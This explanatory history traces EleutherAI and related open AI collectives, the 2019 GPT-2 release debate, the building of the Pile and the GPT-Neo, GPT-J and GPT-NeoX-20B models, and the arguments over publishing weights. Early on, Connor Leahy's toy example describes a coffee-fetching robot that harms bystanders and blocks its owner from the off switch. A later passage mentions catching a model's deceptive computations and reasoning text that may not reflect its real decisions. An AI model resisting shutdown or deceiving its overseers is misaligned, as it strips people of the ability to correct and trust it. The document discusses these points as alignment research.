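# Open AI research collectives, the organisations that grew out of them, and their part in alignment research

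## Open models, alignment and the GPT-2 release decision of 2019

An open AI research collective is a group of mostly unpaid researchers who work together online, with open membership and no common employer. The best known, EleutherAI, began in July 2020 on the chat service Discord, where a few volunteers wanted a freely available copy of GPT-3, then the newest language model from the company OpenAI. People from EleutherAI and similar communities later started companies, research groups and a non-profit institute. Much of their research was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. These communities have disagreed about whether publishing models helps with that problem or makes it worse, and some members have changed their minds.

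A collective has no payroll and often no legal existence, and organisations grow out of it in four ways. Members may leave to found one, as some of EleutherAI's founders did in 2022 with Conjecture, an alignment company. A project may outgrow the collective and become a separate organisation. EleutherAI's biology group had already moved to a separate server by June 2021, according to the collective's first-year retrospective (2021). The collective may itself incorporate, as EleutherAI did in 2023 when it became a non-profit. Outsiders may also build a firm on the models and data that the collective gave away. The term "spin-out" covers organisations formed in either of the first two ways.

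### Weights, training and the inside of a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A fairly short program uses them to calculate the probability of every possible next word after a given text. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or change the model without asking for permission.

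Pretraining is the long first stage that sets those numbers. The developer starts with random values, runs real text through the program, and adjusts the values slightly each time so that the word that comes next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages, totalling 40 gigabytes of text, solely to predict the next word. Those pages happened to include summaries, translations and questions with their answers, so the trained model could summarise, translate and answer questions to a limited extent.

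Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change its behaviour. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then use it to produce reviews with a given star rating and product category. Possession of the weights matters in large part because whoever has them can fine-tune the model without paying for pretraining, which costs far more.

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, illustrates the alignment problem with a toy example in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview. Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. If fetching coffee quickly is its only goal, the robot goes through the wall, runs over the cat and throws grandma out of the way. It also stops its owner from reaching the off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Leahy adds that none of this needs consciousness or a will to live. The instruction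 relied on many assumptions that nobody had spelled out.

It is unclear how well that picture fits a program that predicts text, which is one reason for interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. A model produces millions of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. A researcher can record them, check whether they encode some fact about the input sentence, or overwrite a few and see how the output changes.

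### What an outsider can do with each kind of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model release as a spectrum. At the closed end, people use a chatbot or send requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay on the company's machines. Some companies also let customers fine-tune through the API. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights. A fully open release also includes the training data and code. People often call all downloadable models "open source", though most are only open-weight.

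Most outside evaluators can still only ask a model questions through its interface and read the answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that researchers can't learn very much this way, and they give three reasons.

Their first reason is that the model may change without notice. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had scores that differed by as much as 60% from those of the March versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work on them. The second reason is that a commercial product combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a result. The third is that the interface leaves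 out information researchers need. Suppose a camper in a story has no pillow and fills an old sweater with something. A good test of whether the model's predictions respect the physical world is whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but text output alone does not include those probabilities.

Open weights remove most of these obstacles. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it without the wrapping, and read every probability and every internal number. They cannot tell from the weights alone where a behaviour came from. To trace that, they need the training data and preferably checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. With the data, they can also check whether the test questions were in the training set, in which case a high score means little.

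One of the paper's ten authors works at EleutherAI, which has an obvious stake in the conclusion. But Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models have some uses in research. One striking answer from a closed model is enough to prove that a system has a given ability, and anyone who studies how chatbots affect the public has to study the ones the public uses. They also grant that running an open-weight model oneself can take serious computing power and skill. Their case is strongest for work on a model's internals, because a closed model gives no access to them.

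Despite these gains, releasing model weights for download has a drawback because the publisher cannot take them back. In 2019 OpenAI made this problem central to a public dispute over the release of GPT-2.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the result, but hoped the delay would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss publication norms.

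Much of the press and Twitter saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt. Some people wanted the model released immediately. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, responded to one such appeal and disputed its premise, the near-universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

In May OpenAI named its policy "staged release", in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million one in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Meanwhile,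 four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements with the company.

The results OpenAI published with the full GPT-2 model were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had already released nearly all of the persuasive power it was worried about by August. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy, and produced synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, though OpenAI found no strong evidence that it was happening.

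Solaiman and colleagues based that last finding on monitoring public forums. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little understanding of the technology, and it had died down by mid-May. They say that this method would miss governments and capable criminals, whom they also thought the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse. The evidence therefore covers only the least skilled users over nine months.

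Other groups could also produce the model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. Later that month two master's students, Gokaslan and Cohen, did so. They point out in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that delaying release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that they had copied many of its results with no earlier experience of language modelling. By June 2024 the price of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch had fallen to about $20, according to Willison's *3rd June 2024* (2024). Willison was commenting on a retrospective by Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. Clark concluded that someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

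### Connor Leahy's copy

A third student, Leahy, had worked on replicating GPT-2 before those two. He was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he says he got the computing power by asking Google, which ran a programme that lent researchers its specialised chips, called TPUs. Whenever he mentioned that he had run short, the staff usually gave him more. The final training run took about a week on a machine that he believed to be more powerful than OpenAI's. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project.

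Leahy set out his plan on 6 June 2019 in a long essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", and he invited readers to offer one. One of his arguments was that this particular technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He had already published two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 model OpenAI had released.

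Leahy called off the release a week later. His *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) describes two conversations. In the first, he spent an hour with Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI and learned that the company had argued over its decision far more than its announcement suggested. He liked them but was still not convinced. The second conversation, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, changed his mind.

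It did not persuade him that GPT-2 was dangerous, and he still stood by most of his first essay. His new argument was about precedent. He argued, roughly, that somebody will eventually build a system that really is dangerous, and by then researchers need a settled habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. That habit will not form by itself, because those who publish first gain career advantages and market share over those who wait. The field therefore has to make waiting respectable, even when the worry turns out to be mistaken. If it punishes people for caution, everyone will race and abandon precautions. On this view, overriding OpenAI would do harm whichever side was right about GPT-2.

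That is a better argument than one about the dangers of a particular model, since it still holds if the model turns out to be harmless. But anyone who defers to every safety concern will also defer to insincere ones, and companies have commercial reasons to keep models to themselves. In the discussion of *The Hacker Learns to Trust* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether it was good that only well-funded organisations should have the best models. The same reader thought that Leahy had yielded because important people had treated him with respect. The member who opened the discussion disagreed, noting that Leahy had kept to his plan after the hour with OpenAI. He thought the episode showed how to escape the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people could each take a risky step and the most optimistic of them takes it for everyone. A commenter objected that Leahy should have written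 to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have got in touch without the public announcement.

The model itself was also poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares it with GPT-2 on three standard sets of text. The measure is perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty at each step as roughly a number of equally likely words, so lower is better. The last column gives the best earlier results, as OpenAI listed them in February.

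| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

On all three sets the copy scored worse than the earlier records that GPT-2 had broken, although some of those records belonged to models trained on similar text. Leahy judged his model less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He admitted to beginner's errors in testing it, such as letting training data mix with test data, and said that he had got cold feet and acted rashly. OpenAI had not published its training code or all of its settings, so he had guessed several of the settings. He blamed the result on differences in the training set-up. What OpenAI withheld seems to have slowed him down, at least for a while. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

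Little would have happened if Connor Leahy had published his replica of GPT-2. He thought that someone might have used his weights as a shortcut to a better model, but two other students, Gokaslan and Cohen, published theirs before the end of August, and OpenAI released its own in November. His decision to withhold the weights did almost nothing to keep GPT-2 out of circulation. He kept to it, but Gokaslan and Cohen did not follow his example.

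### GPT-3 stays behind an interface

With GPT-3, OpenAI dropped staged release. In June 2020 it opened an API to selected customers in a private beta. They could send text to the model and get text back, or have it trained further on their own examples, but OpenAI did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. Selling access would pay for its research. The models were so large and costly to run that few outside big companies could have used the weights. And through an API it could respond to misuse, whereas with a published model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI had publicly justified holding back GPT-2 on safety grounds alone, so the commercial reason was new, and outsiders could not tell how much weight each carried.

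OpenAI set strict conditions for using the API. It approved each customer and each use, reviewed every application before it went live, and cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, deception or spam. Academics could apply to a separate programme, which gave priority to work on fairness and representation but had very few places for its tens of thousands of applicants. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while everyone else continued to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

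GPT-3's interface was less restrictive for some kinds of research than what came later. Michaelov and colleagues count GPT-3 among the last closed models whose interface supplied the probabilities of words that the user chose. But nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has since retired it, so the experiments that people ran on it cannot be repeated. Many people never got access. In EleutherAI's retrospective, machine-learning engineer Shivanshu Purohit recalls that he was still waiting for it in August 2020 when he heard, on somebody else's Discord server, about a group that planned to build its own GPT-3.

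## How a Discord group trained open language models, 2020–2022

The group Purohit had heard about was only a few weeks old and had started as a joke. On 3 July 2020 Connor Leahy posted a link to a research paper on a Discord server for machine-learning enthusiasts and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's *FAQ*. The paper almost made it seem possible to train much larger models, and Leahy could still borrow chips from Google, as he had done for his copy of GPT-2. Within days he, Gao and Sid Black had their own server, which they called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

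EleutherAI's members did not expect to get very far in copying GPT-3. In their retrospective, they attributed the attempt partly to the pandemic, which had left them with little better to do. Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier to help establish a habit of caution, but he meant to publish this one because he thought outside researchers needed such models for work on safety.

### Working in public

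*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), written by five of the group's members, is the fullest account of how the group worked. The group existed entirely on its Discord server. Anyone could join, and people were members if they called themselves members. All channels were open except a few for administration and moderation. Participants communicated almost entirely by text rather than video, so newcomers could search a project's history and people in distant time zones could reply hours later. Nobody was on a payroll, many people used pseudonyms, and most had never met.

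The early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and cleaning data.

Members chose their own projects. Someone would read a new paper, try a few experiments alone and recruit others who took an interest. Once the plan was clear enough, they could ask for a share of the group's donated computing power and get a channel for the project. The leaders roughly divided the work, with Leahy setting the general direction and the group's approach to alignment, Stella Biderman coordinating, Gao leading work on the dataset and Black leading model training.

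Phang and colleagues credit this openness with several unplanned benefits. Outside researchers dropped in with advice. The joking tone made people more willing to mention failed experiments, which are useful to know about and hard to find in published papers. A few newcomers with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

Volunteers were hard to retain. People joined projects enthusiastically, then drifted off or delivered their part late or not at all. Outsiders could also take ideas from the open channels and publish them first, especially since industrial labs could run the same experiments faster. Members tried to claim priority by blogging their findings or citing their own tweets, but this did not always work, and they accepted that they would sometimes lose credit. It was also impossible to check every message for information that might help somebody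 do harm. The group thought hard before releasing a model but relied on members' discretion in everyday conversation, which was awkward for people who took catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

All this comes from insiders who were proud of the group, and much of it is anecdote. Phang and colleagues do not count the projects that volunteers abandoned, so readers cannot compare the successes with the failures. But they are right that few groups worked so openly. BigScience, a large collaboration that trained an open multilingual model, coordinated on an invitation-only Slack, and LAION, which builds open image datasets, did much of its research on a second, private server.

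The EleutherAI server had a section for alignment, with technical discussions and reading groups for beginners. The group published some blog posts on the subject, but its interpretability research was still unpublished in October 2022. EleutherAI had built its reputation on a dataset and a series of models.

### Building the Pile

OpenAI had neither released GPT-3's training text nor described it in much detail, so the volunteers had to collect their own. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008. The volunteers judged the plain text it supplied close to unusable for training, and they thought web pages alone were too narrow a source. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that models trained on more varied text cope better with unfamiliar material.

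They responded by combining 22 datasets, 14 of them new, into a collection they called the Pile. It contained 825 gibibytes of text, about 886 billion bytes, and the paper describing it went online on New Year's Day 2021. The table puts the datasets into five groups and gives each group's total share of the text that a model processes in training.

| Group | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional | PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts, arXiv, US court opinions, US patent backgrounds, philosophy papers, US medical grant abstracts | 36.9% |
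| Web | Filtered Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, Stack Exchange, English Wikipedia | 34.8% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 15.0% |
| Code, mathematics, email | GitHub, DeepMind's mathematics problems, Enron emails | 9.0% |
| Dialogue | Film subtitles, Ubuntu chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News, YouTube subtitles | 4.4% |

For the Common Crawl part, the members themselves extracted the text from the raw pages. For the Reddit part, they used votes on Reddit posts as a rough sign that the linked page was worth reading. They then set how often each source would repeat, so that one pass through the Pile includes the filtered Common Crawl once, PubMed Central twice and Wikipedia three times. With these repeats, the total is 1,254 gibibytes.

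Gao and colleagues chose most sources for a particular purpose. They included mathematics problems because language models were bad at arithmetic, patents because they explain technical subjects to lay readers, and books because a model needs long texts to learn to keep track of a story. Books3, a collection of books, came from a private file-sharing site and later drew the group into copyright disputes. The researchers left out logs of Discord conversations because people there might not expect to end up in a public dataset.

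To test whether the Pile was better training data than existing web datasets, Gao and colleagues trained three identical models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Each model trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, from which they had removed passages that overlapped with the tests. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the Pile model had a perplexity of 5.59, where lower is better, against 8.27 for CC-100 and 11.75 for the raw crawl. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the Pile model was right 50.1% of the time, against 49.7% for CC-100 and 43.8% for the raw crawl.

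The Pile model also did far better on held-out parts of the Pile, but this was largely expected, since only this model had trained on a deliberate mixture of court opinions, code and medical papers. The near-tie on LAMBADA is more informative because it suggests that the specialised text had not harmed the model's performance on ordinary prose. Surprisingly, the model trained on the raw crawl did better on the Pile's text than the one trained on CC-100. Gao and colleagues suspected that this was due to CC-100's filter, which had removed text too unlike Wikipedia.

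### Google's chips and GPT-Neo

People often asked why the group did not pool its members' home computers, as some scientific projects do. In its FAQ, EleutherAI gave three reasons. Training requires the machines to exchange results constantly, and home connections are too slow for that. The group would never attract enough volunteers to exceed the computing power it already had. And existing methods could not stop a malicious participant from corrupting the model.

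The group used TPUs borrowed through Google's research programme, which Google could take back at short notice. Their first program, GPT-Neo, relied on Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for dividing a model among many chips. Members spent much of 2020 struggling with the library's poor documentation. By late October they had run a model of 100 billion parameters for a while, but the largest they had trained to completion had 1.3 billion.

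After finishing the Pile, the group trained two GPT-Neo models on it, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members regarded the models as practice for something far bigger and more or less forgot about them, leaving the files on their hard drives for months before the release on 21 March 2021. The public response astonished them. WIRED wrote about the models, and downloads soon passed 100,000.

*GPT-J 6B*, the description EleutherAI published with its next model, compares these models with GPT-3 models of various sizes. It uses LAMBADA and three other tests. In Winogrande, a model works out which of two things a word refers to. In HellaSwag, it picks the most likely continuation of a scene, and in PIQA, it chooses the sensible way to do a physical task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations.

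| Model | Training compute | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 57.2 | 55.0 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 63.6 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
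| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

GPT-Neo was clearly worse than OpenAI's models. The larger version did worse than a GPT-3 model half its size on three of the four tests, although it took nearly three times as much computing to train.

### GPT-J catches up at six billion

In the spring of 2021 the volunteers had spare TPUs while they waited for other hardware. One of them, Ben Wang, wrote a new, simpler training program, Mesh Transformer JAX, with advice from Aran Komatsuzaki on experimental design. The result was GPT-J, a model with 6.05 billion parameters. Training took about five weeks on a block of Google's third-generation TPUs, according to InfoQ (2021), and covered 402 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). EleutherAI released the weights in June.

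GPT-J differed from GPT-3 in two ways that the group kept for its next model. One was how it represented word order. GPT-3 learned a separate set of numbers for every position in the text. GPT-J used rotary embeddings, which rotate some of the numbers that represent a word through angles proportional to its position. When the model compares two words, only the difference between their angles matters, so the comparison reflects how far apart the words are.

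The other change saved time. Each layer of such a model has an attention step (Attn), which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step (FF), which processes each word separately. GPT-3 runs them in turn. GPT-J feeds both the same input x, after a rescaling called layer normalisation (LN), and adds up the results:

x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x))

The chips then have to combine their partial results only once per layer instead of twice, which made training about 15% faster.

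GPT-J was the group's first competitive model. It scored within 1.5 points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all four tests and beat it on Winogrande. The comparison is slightly inexact because the GPT-3 figures in the table are OpenAI's own, from a somewhat different test procedure, and nobody had checked the Pile for copies of these test questions. (OpenAI had a similar problem with some of its tests.) GPT-J had also used about a fifth more computing than the GPT-3 model because it was trained on more text. Even so, a handful of volunteers had reproduced one of the smaller GPT-3 models about a year after OpenAI announced the family.

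In *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2021) found it mysterious that Google supplied computing power for copies of GPT-3 while hardly acknowledging it. He wondered whether the company actually wanted such models to spread. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments for release, but the group had at least made them public. His complaint about Google is fair because whoever lent the chips strongly influenced which models were built.

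### How far away GPT-3 was

The volunteers had set out to copy the largest GPT-3. A standard rule of thumb shows how far they still had to go. For each token of training text, the program multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

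operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-J had 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens:

6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.46 × 10²²

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but both answers are close to the figures in EleutherAI's table. GPT-3 needed nearly 22 times as much computing as GPT-J. It had 29 times as many parameters but was trained on less text. At 22 times GPT-J's five weeks, training GPT-3 on the same machines would have taken a little over two years, assuming that Google kept lending them and that the larger model ran just as efficiently.

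The group had reached a similar answer months earlier. In a VentureBeat interview in early 2021, Leahy said that even with Google's generous supply of TPUs, the group could not train a model of GPT-3's size in under two years. He did not expect this to get easier. He said that whoever had the biggest computer would make the best model, and he saw no way around that.

### CoreWeave's barter

By then another supplier had come forward. CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics processors (GPUs) for film effects and machine learning, approached EleutherAI in December 2020. On 2 January 2021 Biderman announced the terms to the members. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, and in return EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to distil the model into a smaller one that was cheaper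 to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use.

Biderman said the group had been planning the distillation and the publication anyway, and that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly on GPT-3. The company also had a more direct interest. According to VentureBeat, it wanted an open model that its customers could use and offer to others. Customers running such a model would need GPUs, which CoreWeave rented out.

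The move from TPUs to GPUs required new software, which the members named GPT-NeoX and built on two existing packages, Megatron and DeepSpeed. By the spring of 2021 they believed it could train a model with 175 billion parameters. They had hoped to deliver a counterpart to GPT-3 as early as that August, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware by months.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

The group eventually trained a model of 20 billion parameters, described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). CoreWeave supplied twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, 96 in all. The model and the extra numbers needed for training did not fit on one chip, so the group divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and split the work of each block between two chips. One complete copy of the model therefore filled one server. The group trained the twelve copies on different text and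 then combined their adjustments, which was the only step that required communication between servers.

The run took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 472 billion tokens in total. The same formula gives 5.7 × 10²² operations, almost four times the figure for GPT-J but less than a fifth of that for GPT-3. At the speed Black and colleagues report, a run the size of GPT-3's would have occupied all 96 chips for nearly eleven months at best.

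InfoQ (2022) quotes Leahy as saying that the group had enough computing power for only one run at this size. Developers normally try out various settings, such as how much to adjust the model at each training step. The volunteers could not do this at full scale, so they chose an adjustment size between those that OpenAI had published for its 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. Black and colleagues concede that their settings were almost certainly not the best.

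They also found a bug after training had gone too far to restart. The two steps in each layer should have shared one normalisation, as in GPT-J, but a coding mistake gave each its own. Small experiments afterwards suggested that this made no difference. A company might well have kept quiet about the mistake, but an outsider would need to know about it to understand the model's internals.

GPT-NeoX-20B beat Meta's FairSeq 13B, the best open model for comparison, on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four, with six too close to call. It did much worse on HellaSwag, and the group could not explain why. Adding five worked examples to the question improved its scores more than FairSeq's. It was also better at arithmetic than the FairSeq and GPT-3 models the group compared it with, probably because the Pile contains so many equations. Some of this advantage may come from memorisation, since other researchers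 had found that GPT-J got a sum right more often if the sum appeared frequently in the Pile.

A comparison with GPT-3 is harder because OpenAI didn't sell access to a model of about this size. Black and colleagues estimate that the closest models available through its API had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The group also couldn't afford to run all the tests it wanted through the API, so for most tests its only GPT-3 results come from prompts without worked examples.

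CoreWeave claimed on its launch page a statistically significant lead in factual knowledge, with 28.8% of questions right against 26.9% for Curie, the second largest GPT-3 model on sale. The questions appear to come from a standard four-option multiple-choice test, on which blind guessing scores 25%, so both models were barely better than chance. CoreWeave also listed Curie at 1.25 billion parameters, while Black and colleagues put it at 6.7 billion. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of its models.

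For researchers, the model's openness mattered more than its scores. EleutherAI released the weights, the training and evaluation code, and a checkpoint from every thousandth step of the run. The Pile, its training data, was already public. Most developers of large models at the time published a paper but didn't release the model, and almost nobody else offered one of this size that outsiders could study from its training data to its final weights. Running it was still not cheap, since the most economical set-up was two high-end gaming cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning took considerably more.

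### The first firms to sell the models

On 2 February 2022 CoreWeave (2022) announced GooseAI, a service that sold access to GPT-NeoX-20B through an interface much like OpenAI's. It was a joint venture with Anlatan, the firm behind NovelAI. CoreWeave promised savings of over 70% and said that switching took two lines of code. A week later, on 9 February, the model's weights became free to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (EleutherAI, 2022), so CoreWeave's competitors could offer the same model.

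NovelAI was already selling a monthly subscription to a product built on GPT-J, which offered help with writing stories and "virtual companionship". EleutherAI had warned that GPT-J was not fit to deploy without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and that it might produce offensive text without notice. The licence let anyone build a business on the model without asking, so EleutherAI could only advise.

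Larger companies used the Pile. CoreWeave's announcement lists models from AI21, Anthropic, and Microsoft working with Nvidia among those trained on it. AI21 confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile.

In return for its GPUs, CoreWeave got an open model to attract customers and a business selling access to it. It may also have learned how to use GPUs for neural networks. According to Summify's *A100 GPU*, an automatic digest of a podcast with several chief executives, CoreWeave bought A100s and donated them to people working on EleutherAI in order to learn this. The digest is weak evidence, though its account would fit a firm that was moving out of cryptocurrency.

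It is impossible to say how much the arrangement contributed to CoreWeave's later growth, because demand for such chips rose sharply soon afterwards. The company went public in March 2025, raising $1.5 billion. That October it agreed to supply a single customer, the model developer Poolside, with more than 40,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs (CoreWeave, 2025), over 400 times as many chips as had trained GPT-NeoX-20B.

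## The case for releasing the models, and the misuse and copyright disputes that followed

By 2022 anyone could download EleutherAI's models, change them and sell the result. The members had explained why they wanted this a year earlier in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, when they still hoped to replicate the largest GPT-3 model. They called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and said they were "quite certain" release would do more good than harm.

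The members' case for release rests on four premises: other people will build such models anyway, one more model adds hardly any danger, safety research needs the weights, and companies have reasons to play down the risks of their own models. If true, the first two mean that release does little harm, and the last two mean that it does some good. Each premise contains some truth, but most are weaker than the members claimed.

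### "The only secret was that it was possible"

EleutherAI's members thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that a simple, known design kept improving as its developers spent more on it, so anyone with enough money could follow. By EleutherAI's account, OpenAI expected a lead of six months at most. The members listed six other large models, from American, Chinese and Korean developers, and added that if volunteers with donated computing power could build one, just about anyone could. Leahy made the same argument in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, saying that the cost of producing convincing digital content was falling and that nothing EleutherAI did would make much difference to that.

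The 99% figure is a guess, and the volunteers were a poor example because they never built a model as large as GPT-3, even with donated chips. Meta offered researchers a model of that size, OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. The members were right that others would reach that size, but nobody shared such a model within six months.

Timing matters because a release that is bound to happen can still happen too early. One researcher later estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have appeared two months sooner (with a range of one to six months) and OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). These are one person's judgements, but the difference between them is plausible because Meta, which built OPT-175B, had more experienced staff and needed less help. Publication helps the least skilled developers most, and publishing weights helps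 them more than publishing code because they don't have to train the model themselves.

Building a model is also different from releasing it to everyone. Most of the developers on EleutherAI's list kept their weights private. Their models showed that rich organisations could have the technology, which nobody disputed, but not that a malicious individual with few resources would soon have it too.

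### How much danger one more model adds

EleutherAI's members expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm from language models. They reasoned that those actors could pay for their own models, so release would give the technology only to the other 99%, who would cause less than 1% of the harm.

The conclusion follows only if the most dangerous people are also the best funded. That may hold for state propaganda, but it probably doesn't hold for harassment, spam or petty fraud, which need little money and someone inclined to do them. Black and colleagues later argued that companies and governments are far likelier to do large-scale harm with a language model than a random individual is. Even if that is so, publishing the weights lets individuals do harm too, without reducing what governments can do.

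The members also pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for a year without any catastrophe, so a model of the same size could not be "world-endingly dangerous". This is a good argument about catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to ordinary abuse, which was OpenAI's concern with GPT-2.

On ordinary abuse, the members said that language models were only the latest tool for polluting public debate, since troll farms were already cheap and recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation. They called a language model a "Photoshop for text" and noted that nobody had dealt with faked pictures by banning Photoshop. They thought companies that put a model behind a paid interface and claimed credit for safety were engaged in something close to security theatre. The Gradient's 2019 article against releasing GPT-2 had already questioned the Photoshop comparison. The comparison's main weakness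 is that someone using Photoshop has to make each picture, whereas a program connected to a language model can write thousands of messages unattended.

Another worry was that release would speed up the race to build stronger AI. Black and colleagues conceded some risk of this but thought it small, because the laboratories pushing hardest already had better models than GPT-NeoX-20B. They expected the release to mainly benefit people with less money and equipment. They were probably right about the race, but their argument is less reassuring about misuse, because those people include scammers.

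### Research that needs the weights

The positive case for release began with a guess that the first AI system powerful enough to transform society might simply be a much larger transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about it by studying existing transformers while they were still fairly harmless. They would need large ones, since some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, only became noticeable at scale. They would also need the weights, because interpretability research requires them.

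Black and colleagues suggested that researchers could reverse-engineer the model's computations to catch deceptive ones before they caused trouble, or use a language model's grasp of human values to judge and train other systems. Researchers could also make a model write out its reasoning in plain language, although what it writes might have little to do with how it reaches its decisions. Using a model to help with alignment research itself was another suggestion, though this could speed up capabilities research too. Black and colleagues listed seven papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. Biderman later told US senators that withholding GPT-3-like models had hindered research on their limitations and biases.

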